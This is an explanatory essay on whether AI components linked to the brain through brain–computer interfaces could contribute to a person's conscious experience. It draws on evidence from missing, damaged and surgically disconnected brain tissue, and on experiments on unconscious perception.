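# Consciousness in a brain with a growing digital share: could AI components be unconscious parts of a mind?

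## Proposals to add computers to the brain, and the concepts needed to judge them

A brain–computer interface passes signals between a brain and a computer. So far, engineers have built these devices mainly for patients, including people with paralysis who use them to move a cursor. Some technologists expect that later versions will let computers do part of a person's thinking, and eventually most of it. Neuroscientists and philosophers have not settled whether anyone would consciously experience the thinking done by the computers. The answer depends on what experience is, which parts of a brain produce it, and whether a computer could produce it.

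### Kurzweil's synthetic neocortex

The best-known proposal comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and a researcher at Google. In a 2014 talk, he said that nanotechnology could "connect our neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud". Subsense (2026), a company he now advises, quotes these words in a press release. The neocortex is the outer sheet of the brain, and the cloud is a network of remote computers. Tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would carry the signals between them. Miles records an example from Kurzweil in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*. Kurzweil sees the Google co-founder Larry Page approaching and wants something clever to say. The 300 million modules of his own neocortex are not enough, so he calls on a billion more in the cloud.

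In Kurzweil's theory, a module is a small unit of neocortex that learns and recognises one pattern. Some modules, he explained in the talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil on Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking*, respond only to the crossbar of a capital A. Modules higher in the hierarchy respond to the whole letter, those above them to the word "apple", and those many levels further up to irony. The synthetic neocortex would add levels at the top of this hierarchy.

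Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), expects brains to be connected to the cloud in the 2030s. By then, he writes, the non-biological portions of a mind will offer thousands of times the capacity of the biological ones, and by 2045 people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold". He reasons that the skull limits the size of a brain while computing keeps getting cheaper, and concludes that "our thinking will be predominated by the synthetic neocortex" (quoted in Sabin, *Ray Kurzweil Has a Prediction About Linking Our Brains to the Cloud*). That conclusion also requires that people use the added capacity for most of their thinking. A person with a very fast computer on their desk may still do most of their thinking without it.

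Kurzweil has given two different descriptions of what the link would be like for the person. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he said that people would "shift our awareness" to include the cloud as well as the brain, and that it would "feel the same". In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he said that people would not know whether an answer had come from the biological brain or from the "AI extender". The first description implies that the person would feel the work done in the cloud, while the second requires only that they feel the answers.

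The hardware is far behind the proposal. In September 2026 Kurzweil became a product and vision adviser to Subsense, a startup in Palo Alto. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a plan in which the user inhales charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap with magnetic coils controls them to stimulate neurons in chosen areas or read their activity. The company has a non-functional mock-up of the cap and is running experiments on mice. It hopes to start human trials as soon as 2027, with Parkinson's disease and epilepsy as the likely first uses, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Miles that he thought the 2030s too early for brain nanobots in general, because they would need a power source and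 would have to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies and avoid damaging the proteins and sugars in the narrow spaces between brain cells. Kurzweil's dates may well be wrong, but the question about experience does not depend on them.

In *The Future of the Mind*, the neurologist Steven Novella (2025) pictures the merger differently, as the addition of a silicon "third hemisphere" to the brain. He writes that each half of the brain can generate consciousness independently, but that the connections between them are so dense that they work as one mind. He concludes that a silicon hemisphere with equally good connections should join that mind too, and that after years with it, a person might not notice the death of the biological halves. Novella gives no evidence for his premise about the hemispheres, and his argument relies on an analogy between living tissue and silicon, which is the point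 in dispute. He also grants that a silicon brain might act as if it had experience but have none.

### The parts of the brain, and what an interface does to them

The neocortex is a folded sheet, two to four millimetres thick, with six layers. All mammals, and no other animals, have one. In humans it makes up about nine tenths of the cerebral cortex and roughly three quarters of the whole brain, and it carries out much of the processing for perception, language, planning and voluntary movement. The subcortex lies beneath it. It includes the thalamus, which passes most sensory signals on to the cortex, and the brainstem, which regulates breathing and wakefulness. The cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the head that is densely packed with neurons, helps coordinate movement, among other things.

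The size of a brain region is a poor guide to how many neurons it contains. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the cells in the brains of four men and found an average of about 86 billion neurons. Some 69 billion were in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The rest of the brain, including the structures that keep a person awake and breathing, held fewer than 1 billion, or less than one neuron in a hundred. Kurzweil's figure of 300 million modules does not come from a count of this kind. Anatomists describe the neocortex as repeating columns about half a millimetre wide, but they define the columns in conflicting ways, and some doubt that the column is a useful unit.

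Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. An interface reads from a brain by recording these pulses, or the combined activity of many cells, and a program translates the pattern into an output such as a cursor movement. An interface writes to a brain by applying a current or a field that changes which neurons fire. In both cases it records or changes neural activity, not thoughts directly. In Kurzweil's proposal, any result from the cloud would therefore reach the person as a change in the firing of their own neurons. Brain tissue alone might then produce the whole experience of receiving the answer, whatever happened in the computer.

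### Experience, and three things it is not

Experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like for someone to see, feel or think. The taste of coffee and the ache of a tooth are examples. Thomas Nagel made the phrase "what it is like" standard in his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, where he argued that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature.

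Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, which is different from consciousness. A chess program is intelligent in one narrow field, whether or not it feels anything. Almost everyone now accepts that a newborn baby in pain feels a great deal, though it can solve very few problems. Kurzweil writes of expanding "our intelligence and consciousness" together, but the advantages he cites for computers (speed, memory, extra layers of processing) directly concern only intelligence.

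Experience is also different from wakefulness. People have vivid experiences in dreams, and some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes and cycle between sleep and waking without any sign of awareness.

The hardest distinction is between experience and the availability of information for report. Information is available if a person can state it, reason with it or act on it deliberately. The philosopher Ned Block separated the two in 1995 with the example of someone deep in conversation who realises that a drill has been running outside for some time. Block thought the person had experienced the noise all along, before the information became available to them. His critics reply that there is no evidence the person experienced the drill before noticing it. The disagreement is hard to settle because nearly all evidence about experience comes from what people say or do. If a computer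 sends an answer to the brain, the person can report the answer, but this is not evidence that the computation behind it was experienced.

### Three possible answers for a digital component

A digital component here means a program and its hardware, inside or outside the skull, that exchanges signals with a brain and does part of a person's cognitive work. Suppose such a component works out a route across a city, and the person then knows where to turn. The person clearly experiences knowing the way, but it is uncertain whether the process of working out the route is also experienced.

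The component may contribute to the person's experience, as parts of the visual cortex seem to. Its processing would then affect the person's experience directly, not only through the answers it delivers. The component may instead be unconscious, so that nobody experiences its processing. Or it may have a separate consciousness, so that there is something it is like to be the component, but the person does not share that experience, just as a passenger does not share a taxi driver's.

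Novella's third hemisphere might join the person's mind, as he expects. It might instead be what philosophers call a zombie, a thing that behaves as if it were conscious but feels nothing. Or, if a hemisphere can be conscious independently, a silicon one with poor connections to the others might have experiences of its own. The person could not tell an unconscious component from a separately conscious one, because they would receive only its results in both cases, so their reports cannot show which it is. Showing that the component is part of the person's mind, as defenders of the "extended mind" thesis say of some notebooks and phones, would not settle the question either, because a part of a mind can be unconscious.

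### Unconscious by role and unconscious by substrate

There are two quite different reasons why a component might be unconscious, and writers on the subject often run them together.

One reason a component might be unconscious is the job it does. Someone tries to recall an actor's name, gives up, and has the name come to mind ten minutes later. Living neurons did the search, but the person felt none of it. Neurons also underlie the thoughts the person did feel, so the search was unconscious because of its place in the workings of the brain, not because of its material. A component that is unconscious for this kind of reason is unconscious by role.

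The other is its material or physical construction. Most people assume that a pocket calculator feels nothing when it adds up a restaurant bill, although doing the same sum in one's head feels like something. If the reason is that electronic circuits of that kind cannot produce experience, the calculator is unconscious by substrate, and so is any component built from such circuits, whatever its job and however well engineers connect it to a brain. But a calculator is also far simpler than a brain and organised differently, which might instead explain the lack of feeling. Isolating the effect of the material would require a chip with the same organisation as the tissue it was compared with, and nobody has built one for any sizeable part of a human brain.

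Experiments on people can show which jobs the brain does without experience, so they are direct evidence about role. They are much weaker evidence about substrate, because the processing they examine takes place in living tissue. Beliefs about substrate rest mostly on theory and thought experiments. Playboy's *The Singularity* (2010) reported that David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, told a 2009 conference that there was "no difference in principle between neurons and silicon". If he is right, a component might still be unconscious because of its role, but not because it is made of silicon.

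### Addition and replacement

In an addition, digital components join a brain that stays intact, as with Kurzweil's synthetic neocortex. In a replacement, they replace brain tissue. Chalmers recommended replacement "neuron by neuron, staying conscious throughout" to anyone who wanted to move their mind into a computer. Novella's third hemisphere starts as an addition and becomes a replacement when the biological hemispheres die.

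An unconscious addition need not take away any experience that the brain already produces. With a replacement, it matters more why the component is unconscious. If a chip takes over a job that the brain was doing without experience, no experience is lost. If it replaces tissue that produced experience, and chips cannot produce any, then that experience ends, even if the person goes on talking and acting as before. An addition can also start to act as a replacement without any surgery, as when a person leaves it work that their own brain used to do.

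### What "digital share" measures

The digital share is the fraction of a person's cognitive work that digital components do. The figure means little without a stated way of counting the work. For example, a tax adviser might spend a day with a component linked to her brain. If the component completes four of her ten tasks, such as checking sums and translating a letter, its share is 40% by tasks. If it settles two of the 20 decisions that come up, its share is 10% by decisions. Kurzweil told Science Friday that about a trillion calculations per second would match human performance. If her brain is counted at that rate and the component runs at 99 trillion, its share is about 99% by operations.

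| Measure | Brain | Component | Digital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 1 trillion | 99 trillion | 99% |
| Tasks completed | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Decisions made | 18 | 2 | 10% |

All three figures describe the same day. The operations figure is the least certain, because nobody knows how many operations a brain should count as performing. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged that a thousand trillion operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match a brain. Using that number for the brain lowers the component's share of operations from 99% to 9%.

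Kurzweil's forecast of a mostly non-biological mind rests on measures of this first kind. Adding a billion cloud modules to 300 million biological ones would make the digital share 77%, and a thousandfold advantage in capacity would make it 99.9%. Even then, the biological part might still make nearly all the decisions. None of these measures tracks experience, since they count work the same way whether or not anyone feels it. If we measured work by counting neurons, the cerebellum would do four fifths of the work in an ordinary brain.

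## What missing, damaged and disconnected brain tissue shows

The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, and some people have lived their whole lives without one. If experience depended on the number of neurons at work, these people should have only about a fifth as much of it as others. Neurologists can compare them with people who lack other parts of the brain, and with people who have had one part surgically disconnected from the rest. These comparisons mainly help to show which parts of the brain a person needs to feel anything, and how those parts have to be connected.

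### The cerebellum

People with cerebellar agenesis are born without a cerebellum. Some of them have only mild or moderate trouble with movement, according to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (Masi, 2023). Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, points out that the effects vary and are sometimes severe, but agrees that these people seem to have experience, as far as anyone can assess it. Damage to the cerebellum in adulthood usually impairs balance and coordination but leaves the person conscious.

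Coppola nevertheless thinks that researchers dismiss the cerebellum too quickly. Patients with injuries confined to it can develop psychosis-like symptoms and changes in emotion and working memory. One 38-year-old had hallucinations and uncontrollable emotional outbursts after surgeons removed a tumour from the cerebellum. Brain scans also repeatedly show differences in the cerebellum when researchers compare conscious people with unconscious ones, though this result often appears only in the supplementary material. Coppola concludes that the cerebellum helps determine what a person experiences, even though a person can have experience without it.

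His cases are compatible with the cerebellum being unconscious. If the signals it sends to the cortex go wrong, the person's perceptions and moods may change whether or not the person feels the cerebellum's processing. The same is true of a digital component that sends its answers to a brain. Agenesis is also limited evidence, since a brain that grows up without a cerebellum may come to do some of the cerebellum's work elsewhere. Still, the cerebellum probably adds little experience of its own. Its material can't be the reason, because it consists of living neurons like the rest of the brain. Integrated information theory, which a later section covers, attributes the difference to wiring. A digital component with most of a mind's processing units could likewise add little or nothing to what the person feels.

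### Whether experience needs a neocortex

Most neuroscientists think that experience arises in the cerebral cortex. Damage to the main visual area at the back of the cortex can make a person blind, and damage to certain later visual areas can take away the experience of colour. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, cite these losses in support of the cortical view. But a person who loses sight or colour still has other experiences, so these cases don't show whether someone with no cortex could feel anything.

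In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues that consciousness doesn't require a cortex. His case begins with operations that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper described in 1954. To treat epilepsy, they removed large pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic while talking to the patients. In the 750 operations they drew on, patients lost particular abilities or kinds of information, but removing even sizeable areas of cortex never interrupted their consciousness.

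Absence seizures did interrupt consciousness. A person having one stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on, with no memory of the gap. The abnormal electrical pattern starts in both hemispheres at once, and Penfield and Jasper never fully reproduced it by stimulating the cortex. They inferred that it began in the upper brainstem, in a system connected to both hemispheres, and that consciousness depended on this system working together with the cortex. The inference is weaker now than in 1954, because Hanneke Meeren and colleagues have since traced the start of similar seizures in rats to a small area of cortex.

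Merker went further than Penfield and Jasper, arguing that experience arises in a system running from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the forebrain. The cortex handles a huge amount of information in parallel, he says, but an animal can follow only one course of action at a time. It has to settle what to attend to, what it needs and what to do next, and these choices depend on one another. In his account, the system combines these choices, and the cortex makes the contents of experience far richer. If he is right, a person with a working upper brainstem and no cortex should still have some simple kind of experience.

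#### Children and animals without a cortex

Children with hydranencephaly come close to being such people. They lose most of the cortex before birth, and fluid fills the space. Doctors have usually expected them to remain in a vegetative state, awake but showing no sign of awareness.

Merker joined an internet group for the children's carers, read more than 26,000 of their messages, and spent a week with five of the families in October 2004. The children were between ten months and five years old, and Science News reported that each was missing roughly 80% of the brain. Solms (2019) quotes Merker's account of the week in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*. The children smiled and laughed, and they cried and arched their backs when they disliked something. They responded differently to familiar people and preferred certain toys and tunes. Some worked switches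 to start a favourite toy. They also had absence seizures, which their parents recognised as lapses. Merker took this as weighty evidence of consciousness, since a child has to be conscious before consciousness can lapse.

Alan Shewmon and colleagues had already assessed four such children in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999). All four had small remnants of cortex, and neurologists had predicted with complete certainty that they would be in a permanent vegetative state. According to Coppola, the four could tell toys apart and play with them, preferred some kinds of music, and were anxious around strangers. Shewmon's group argued that the prediction tends to be self-fulfilling, because people who expect a child never to be aware give the child little to respond to. These four children's carers had bonded with them and raised them much as they would other children.

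Parents may see more in a child's behaviour than is there, but a survey of over 100 carers gives some reassurance. Carers said that 91% of the children recognised family members, but also that 91% did not show where on their body they felt pain. Wishful carers would probably have said that the children did both.

Coppola also found one modern case, a three-year-old girl, in which the clinicians reported no remaining cortex. She recognised her mother's voice, cried and laughed, and seemed to feel pain without locating it. One clinician told Coppola that the girl "definitely felt emotions". This is a personal impression of a single child, and a scan might miss a small remnant of cortex. In an older case, an examination after death found no neocortex in a child who had been in a vegetative state but had shown simple learning.

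Animal experiments partly avoid the problem of remnants, because surgeons can remove the cortex and check afterwards how much remains. Coppola's review describes rats without a cortex that mate, groom themselves, look after their young and play almost as other rats do. They do worse at hoarding food, skilled movement and the harder kinds of learning. Cats that lose the cortex soon after birth are hard to tell from other cats for the first month.

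A young brain may rewire itself so that deeper structures take over work the cortex would have done, but this cannot explain all of the behaviour. Animals that lose the cortex as adults also eat, show fear and anger, seek human company and learn some things, though they do worse than animals operated on as newborns in some respects, such as caring for their young.

The evidence from monkeys, which are closer to humans, is thin. In 1914 Karplus and Kreidl reported on seven that survived for more than a day after losing both hemispheres. Only one recovered much function, and the researchers sometimes found afterwards that scraps of cortex had been left behind. Travis and Woolsey later removed the neocortex from two adult macaques in stages, and one could stand up and walk unaided. Neither team thought its monkeys had recovered as much as they could have.

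Coppola concludes, tentatively, that the subcortex is enough for a basic form of experience, given a body and an environment to act in.

#### Replies to Merker

Key and colleagues object first that the children may have enough cortex to feel with. Merker wrote that some keep parts of it at the back, underneath and along the midline. He did not measure how much cortex the five children he met had, and he gave them no controlled tests of what they could sense. His sample was also unusual, because most children with hydranencephaly die in infancy and he met only ones well enough to travel. Coppola answers that the remaining tissue is highly abnormal and may not work, but nobody has shown whether it does in these children.

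People have long objected that behaviour is poor evidence of experience. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Eduard Pflüger pulled the paw of a headless frog, and the frog tucked it under its belly. He concluded that an animal could feel without a brain, which almost nobody now accepts. His contemporary Friedrich Goltz held that an animal's responses tell us nothing certain or probable about what it feels. Key and colleagues add that doctors have seen many reflexes in adults under ether and in children who lacked the midbrain as well as the cortex. In blindsight, which the next section describes, people respond to objects that they say they cannot see.

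I would be too quick, however, to treat all behaviour alike.

The children learned to work switches and came to prefer particular tunes, whereas a headless frog tucks in its paw the same way every time. This difference makes it more plausible that the children had experiences, but does not prove it, since people can learn some things without being aware of them.

Key and colleagues also dispute the evidence about the midbrain. Removing the superior colliculus, a structure in the roof of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes, has only modest effects on vision in rodents and primates, while damage to the visual cortex causes blindness in humans. This counts against the idea that seeing happens in the colliculus, but it is weaker evidence against Merker's wider system, which includes the colliculus and several other structures. Cats that lose part of the visual cortex stop responding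 to things on one side, but further damage to the colliculus can bring some of the response back. The cortical injury had apparently thrown a working midbrain out of balance, which caused part of the loss.

#### Damage to the brainstem, and the vegetative state

Everyone in the dispute agrees that a person needs the brainstem to be conscious. Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, notes that the smallest brainstem injuries known to cause coma lie in or near the parabrachial nuclei, clusters of cells in the pons. He argues that if experience were a function of the cortex, removing the cortex should abolish it, but that only losing the brainstem does so.

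But a part can be necessary without being where experience arises. Unplugging a lamp turns it off, but the light does not come from the socket. Anton Coenen made a similar point in a reply to Merker, *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007). He accepted that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but held that experience also seems to require the thalamus and cortex. Solms's argument therefore depends on the disputed claim that animals and children without a cortex feel something.

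The vegetative state is weaker evidence for the cortical view than it first appears. Adults with massive damage to both sides of the cortex typically end up in it, but Merker replies that such damage also disrupts the many brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from the cortex. Coppola adds that the usual causes, such as poisoning or a failure of the brain's energy supply, are likely to harm deeper structures directly. He cites a clinical textbook whose authors were surprised by how little evidence there was that destroying the cortex alone produces the condition. Doctors also diagnose it from behaviour and often get it wrong. Schiff (2005) describes rare vegetative patients who produce fragments of behaviour, apparently from networks that have survived in isolation. Some brain tissue can evidently keep working in an organised way in a person who shows no other sign of awareness.

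The blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* suggested looking beyond behaviour to how the children sleep. If their sleep had phases that differed in the way dreaming and dreamless sleep do, this would be weak evidence of experience. It would be weak because the brainstem produces the rapid eye movements and limp muscles of dreaming sleep, and could produce them even if the child did not dream.

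The researchers interviewed in Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* disagree. Matthias Michel, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, holds that even seeing a dim light "would require something like the cortex". He says he would reconsider if stimulating the subcortex restored the feeling of pain to someone who had lost it through cortical damage. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, leans towards the view that consciousness needs the cortex but thinks the evidence is too weak to settle it. That seems the fairest reading, because the evidence from children and animals makes it plausible that some feeling survives without a neocortex, but nobody has shown that it does. Merker agrees that the richness of ordinary human experience depends on the cortex.

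If Merker is right, adding a billion cloud modules from Kurzweil's synthetic neocortex would change what a person feels only through the signals that eventually reached the upper brainstem. If Michel is right, experience arises in the kind of processing the cortex does, and a synthetic cortex might do that processing too. Michel doesn't require the same anatomy, since he thinks birds are conscious even though they have no neocortex, only a structure that does similar work. But birds are made of living cells, so their example doesn't show that silicon could also support consciousness.

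### Whether a neocortex is enough

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by disconnecting the diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere. In a hemispherotomy, they cut one hemisphere's links to the other hemisphere, the thalamus, the brainstem and other deep structures. They leave it in the skull with its blood supply, and the child lives on with the remaining hemisphere. The disconnected hemisphere keeps its neurons and many of the connections between them, but it receives no sensory input, except smell in some cases, and cannot move the body.

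The child cannot say whether the disconnected hemisphere feels anything, because speech comes from the connected one. In 2020 the philosopher Tim Bayne, with Seth and the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini, coined the term "island of awareness" for experience that doesn't depend on input from the outside world and can't be expressed through behaviour. An isolated hemisphere might be such an island, perhaps with something like dreams. If so, it would have what this report calls a separate consciousness.

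#### What brain scans found

*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports brain scans of two boys, taken about three years after surgeons disconnected their right hemispheres. One boy attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages, and the other was bilingual and at nursery school. Blood flow in the isolated hemispheres was low, but activity in different areas within them still rose and fell together, in much the same networks as in an ordinary brain, which surprised the researchers.

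They then used a program they had trained on brain scans to distinguish 19 brain-injured adults in a vegetative state from 26 in a minimally conscious state, who show some signs of awareness, such as following a command. The program gave the healthy hemispheres a higher probability of belonging to the minimally conscious group than it gave the isolated ones. This suggests a lower level of consciousness in the isolated tissue, but the test was crude, because a boy who speaks three languages fits neither of the program's two categories.

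A later study of more patients again found intact networks in the isolated hemisphere, including the default mode network, a set of areas active when people daydream. The researchers took this as a possible sign of an island of awareness. But these networks can persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthetic and in coma, so finding them is weak evidence that anyone is having an experience. The two hemispheres also share blood vessels, and Blauwblomme and colleagues traced one unexpected link in their scans to blood flow.

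#### What the electrical recordings found

Bayne, Seth and Massimini then joined a study that measured electrical activity directly. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) used EEG recordings, made with electrodes on the scalp, from ten children treated in Milan. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The first recording took place within a year before surgery, when the children were 2 to 11 years old, and the second took place 7 to 35 months after surgery. The children were awake both times, and the researchers left out any stretch with epileptic activity.

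The first measure was the strength of slow waves, between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second (Hz). Large waves at this rate are typical of deep sleep. After surgery, slow waves became stronger in the disconnected cortex of all ten children but did not change significantly in the other hemisphere.

The second measure, the spectral exponent, describes how quickly the power of the signal falls as frequency rises. If power P at frequency f follows the rule

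P(f) ∝ f^β,

then β is the exponent. With β = −1, the signal has a tenth as much power at 10 Hz as at 1 Hz. With β = −2, it has a hundredth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity dominates. The measure has an advantage here, because it depends on the balance between slow and fast activity, and a shrunken hemisphere with a weaker signal overall would not distort it as much.

After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. The researchers compared the values with recordings from 44 healthy children taking a daytime nap. Sleep without rapid eye movements has three stages, from N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest.

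| Part of the cortex | Before surgery | After surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | Between wakefulness and N1 | Between N2 and N3 |
| Matching area on the other side | Close to wakefulness | Close to wakefulness |

In nine of the ten children, the disconnected cortex had a value outside the range for healthy, awake children. In the tenth, it was lower than all but one of the waking values. Part of each child's cortex was thus in a state like deep sleep while the child was awake, in some cases nearly three years after the operation.

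The match with sleep was not exact. The slow waves were smaller and longer than in healthy sleepers, and the isolated cortex produced no sleep spindles, short bursts of faster activity that begin in the thalamus. Both differences make sense in tissue that has lost its connection to the thalamus.

The operation that disconnected a whole hemisphere also cut the healthy hemisphere's links to it, yet the healthy hemisphere stayed in a waking state. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the disconnected cortex slowed down mainly because it had lost its input from the subcortex. Cortex apparently needs that input to stay in a waking state, so a neocortex on its own is probably not enough for experience. Living material is not enough either, since the isolated hemisphere is made of the same kind of tissue as the healthy one, though living material may still be necessary.

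#### How far sleep-like activity can show that experience is absent

There are good reasons to take the slow waves seriously. During a slow wave, many cortical neurons briefly fall silent together, so they cannot sustain the complex back-and-forth signalling that consciousness requires according to several theories. The spectral exponent has also been accurate in cases where behaviour is misleading. For example, people under ketamine anaesthesia do not respond to the world but later report having dreamed, and the exponent is consistent with those reports.

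Researchers have also woken sleepers repeatedly and asked what was going through their minds. Sleepers with more slow and less fast brain activity just before waking were less likely to report a dream. Colombo and colleagues find that activity in the isolated cortex closely resembles the pattern that comes before a report of no experience at all.

The evidence is still indirect. Researchers check these measures against what people report or, in patients who cannot report anything, against a diagnosis based on behaviour. Neither check is possible for an isolated hemisphere, so researchers have to assume that a pattern that accompanies a lack of experience in a whole brain means the same in part of one.

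Even in whole brains, slow waves don't reliably indicate unconsciousness. In a large survey, people woken from N3 (slow-wave) sleep reported some experience about 30% of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small area whose activity differs from its surroundings, and the study used only 19 of them. The tissue was already diseased before surgery, and its activity was already slightly slow.

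Colombo and colleagues therefore say only that their results fit with absent or reduced awareness. They suggest recording from inside the skull, or applying a magnetic pulse to the isolated cortex and measuring how complex its response is. In children whose isolated hemisphere still receives smell signals, researchers could test whether it distinguishes familiar odours from new ones. A positive result would show that the hemisphere processes smells, though perhaps without conscious experience.

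On current evidence, an isolated hemisphere is more likely to be unconscious than to be an island of awareness. In discussing a silicon third hemisphere, Novella assumed that each half of the brain can generate consciousness independently. He is right that one hemisphere is enough, since people who have lost the other remain conscious. But their surviving hemisphere is still attached to a thalamus and a brainstem, and a silicon hemisphere might need something that does the same job.

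### How large a link two parts need to share one mind

In split-brain surgery, another treatment for epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Both hemispheres keep their connections to the subcortex, the senses and the body, and both stay awake. Split-brain patients therefore resemble a person with a working but poorly connected component more closely than hemispherotomy patients do.

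Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others tested such patients from the 1960s onwards. When a word appears briefly on the left of a screen, it reaches only the right hemisphere. In most people speech depends on the left hemisphere, so the patient says they saw nothing. Yet their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, can pick out the object the word names. Blauwblomme and colleagues summarise the research as showing that one hemisphere is not conscious of what the other perceives and thinks, but that the patients still experience themselves as one person.

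Some researchers conclude that split-brain patients have two streams of experience. The patients' sense of unity does not rule this out, because the left hemisphere controls speech and what they say may reflect only that hemisphere's experience. Others think each patient is one person whose perception is divided. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two patients could indicate whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, equally well in speech or with either hand. The patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Critics of the one-person view reply that simple information, such as the position of a spot, could cross between the hemispheres through the subcortex, or that one hemisphere could pick up cues from movements the other controls.

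Brain scans have not shown which of these views is right. In some patients, the activity of the two hemispheres is as closely matched as in other people, while in others the match is weaker but still present. The subcortex connects both hemispheres and could keep their activity matched without passing much detail between them.

In a 2025 study that bears more directly on the size of the link, Tyler Santander and colleagues compared patients whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely with patients who had kept part of it. After a complete cut, the activity of the two hemispheres was much less coordinated. But in one patient who still had about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum, the hemispheres worked together much as they do in an intact brain. That small fraction of the original link was apparently enough to keep them coordinated, and the patient also lacked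 the usual split-brain symptoms.

This finding makes it more plausible that a component could join a person's mind without matching every fibre of the brain's own wiring. But it concerns coordination and behaviour, and two hemispheres might coordinate well without sharing an experience. A single patient is also weak evidence.

The corpus callosum contains roughly 200 million fibres, so a one-centimetre remnant probably contains many millions, whereas present brain implants typically have at most a few thousand electrodes. The fibres also connect two hemispheres that developed together and had exchanged signals for years before the operation. An artificial hemisphere of the kind proposed by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe would have no such history with the brain it joined, so it might need a wider link, or years of use, to reach the same degree of coordination.

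## What the intact brain does without awareness

Split-brain patients can act on a word that they say they never saw. People with undamaged brains do something similar all day. A reader understands a sentence without noticing how they steer their eyes or sort out the grammar, and someone who trips has often regained their balance before they notice. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the cone cells of one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits per second, while the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million. The retina must therefore compress the signal more than tenfold, without our feeling it, before it reaches the brain.

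Everyday examples show that the brain processes a lot unconsciously, but they don't show how far this processing can go. To find its limits, researchers compare how the brain responds to the same thing when a person sees it and when they fail to see it.

### Comparing the seen with the unseen

An experimenter chooses a picture so faint or brief that people notice it only some of the time. They show it many times without changing it, mix in blank trials to check for guessing, and ask after each trial whether the person saw anything. They then sort the trials by the answers. The same light reached the eye in both groups, so a difference in behaviour or brain activity should be related to seeing.

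But this difference in brain activity may not be the experience itself. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, point out that people are more likely to see a faint picture when they happen to be alert, so part of the difference comes before the experience. People who see the picture also prepare to say so, which adds activity afterwards. To deal with the second problem, some researchers ask for no report and use eye movements or the strength of the picture to infer what the person probably saw.

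Masking is another way to hide a stimulus. The experimenter shows a word or number very briefly, with a meaningless pattern just before or after it, and people see only the pattern. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues used masking to test whether people can process the meaning of a number they don't see. Each trial had four steps:

| Step | What appeared | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random letters | 71 milliseconds |
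| 2 | Hidden number | 43 milliseconds |
| 3 | Random letters | 71 milliseconds |
| 4 | Visible number | 200 milliseconds |

People pressed a key with one hand if the visible number was larger than 5 and with the other hand if it was smaller. When the researchers asked them to look for the hidden number instead, they could not reliably tell whether it was there. Yet in the original task they answered about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers fell on the same side of 5. A hidden 9 sped up responses to a visible 6 and slowed responses to a visible 4. Electrodes on the scalp also picked up slight preparation of the hand that matched the hidden number.

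People might have learned to link the shape of a 9 with one hand, since the same few numbers kept appearing. Lionel Naccache and Dehaene therefore repeated the experiment in 2001 with hidden numbers that never appeared as visible ones, and still found the effect. The brain had apparently compared the unseen numbers with 5, which requires processing their value.

### Blindsight

Some people with damage to the main visual area of the cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied the best-known case, a patient called D.B. After surgeons removed part of his right visual cortex, he reported seeing nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. When the researchers had him guess where a light was, or whether a line was upright or horizontal, he did far better than chance and was surprised when they told him. In 2008,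 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man with damage to the visual cortex on both sides who walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything, though he was blind by ordinary tests. Signals from the eye can still reach other visual areas through smaller pathways, which probably explains these abilities.

The case for blindsight is that patients say "no" when asked whether they see something, but choose correctly when forced to pick between alternatives. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that these patients have weak, degraded visual experience and are reluctant to call it seeing.

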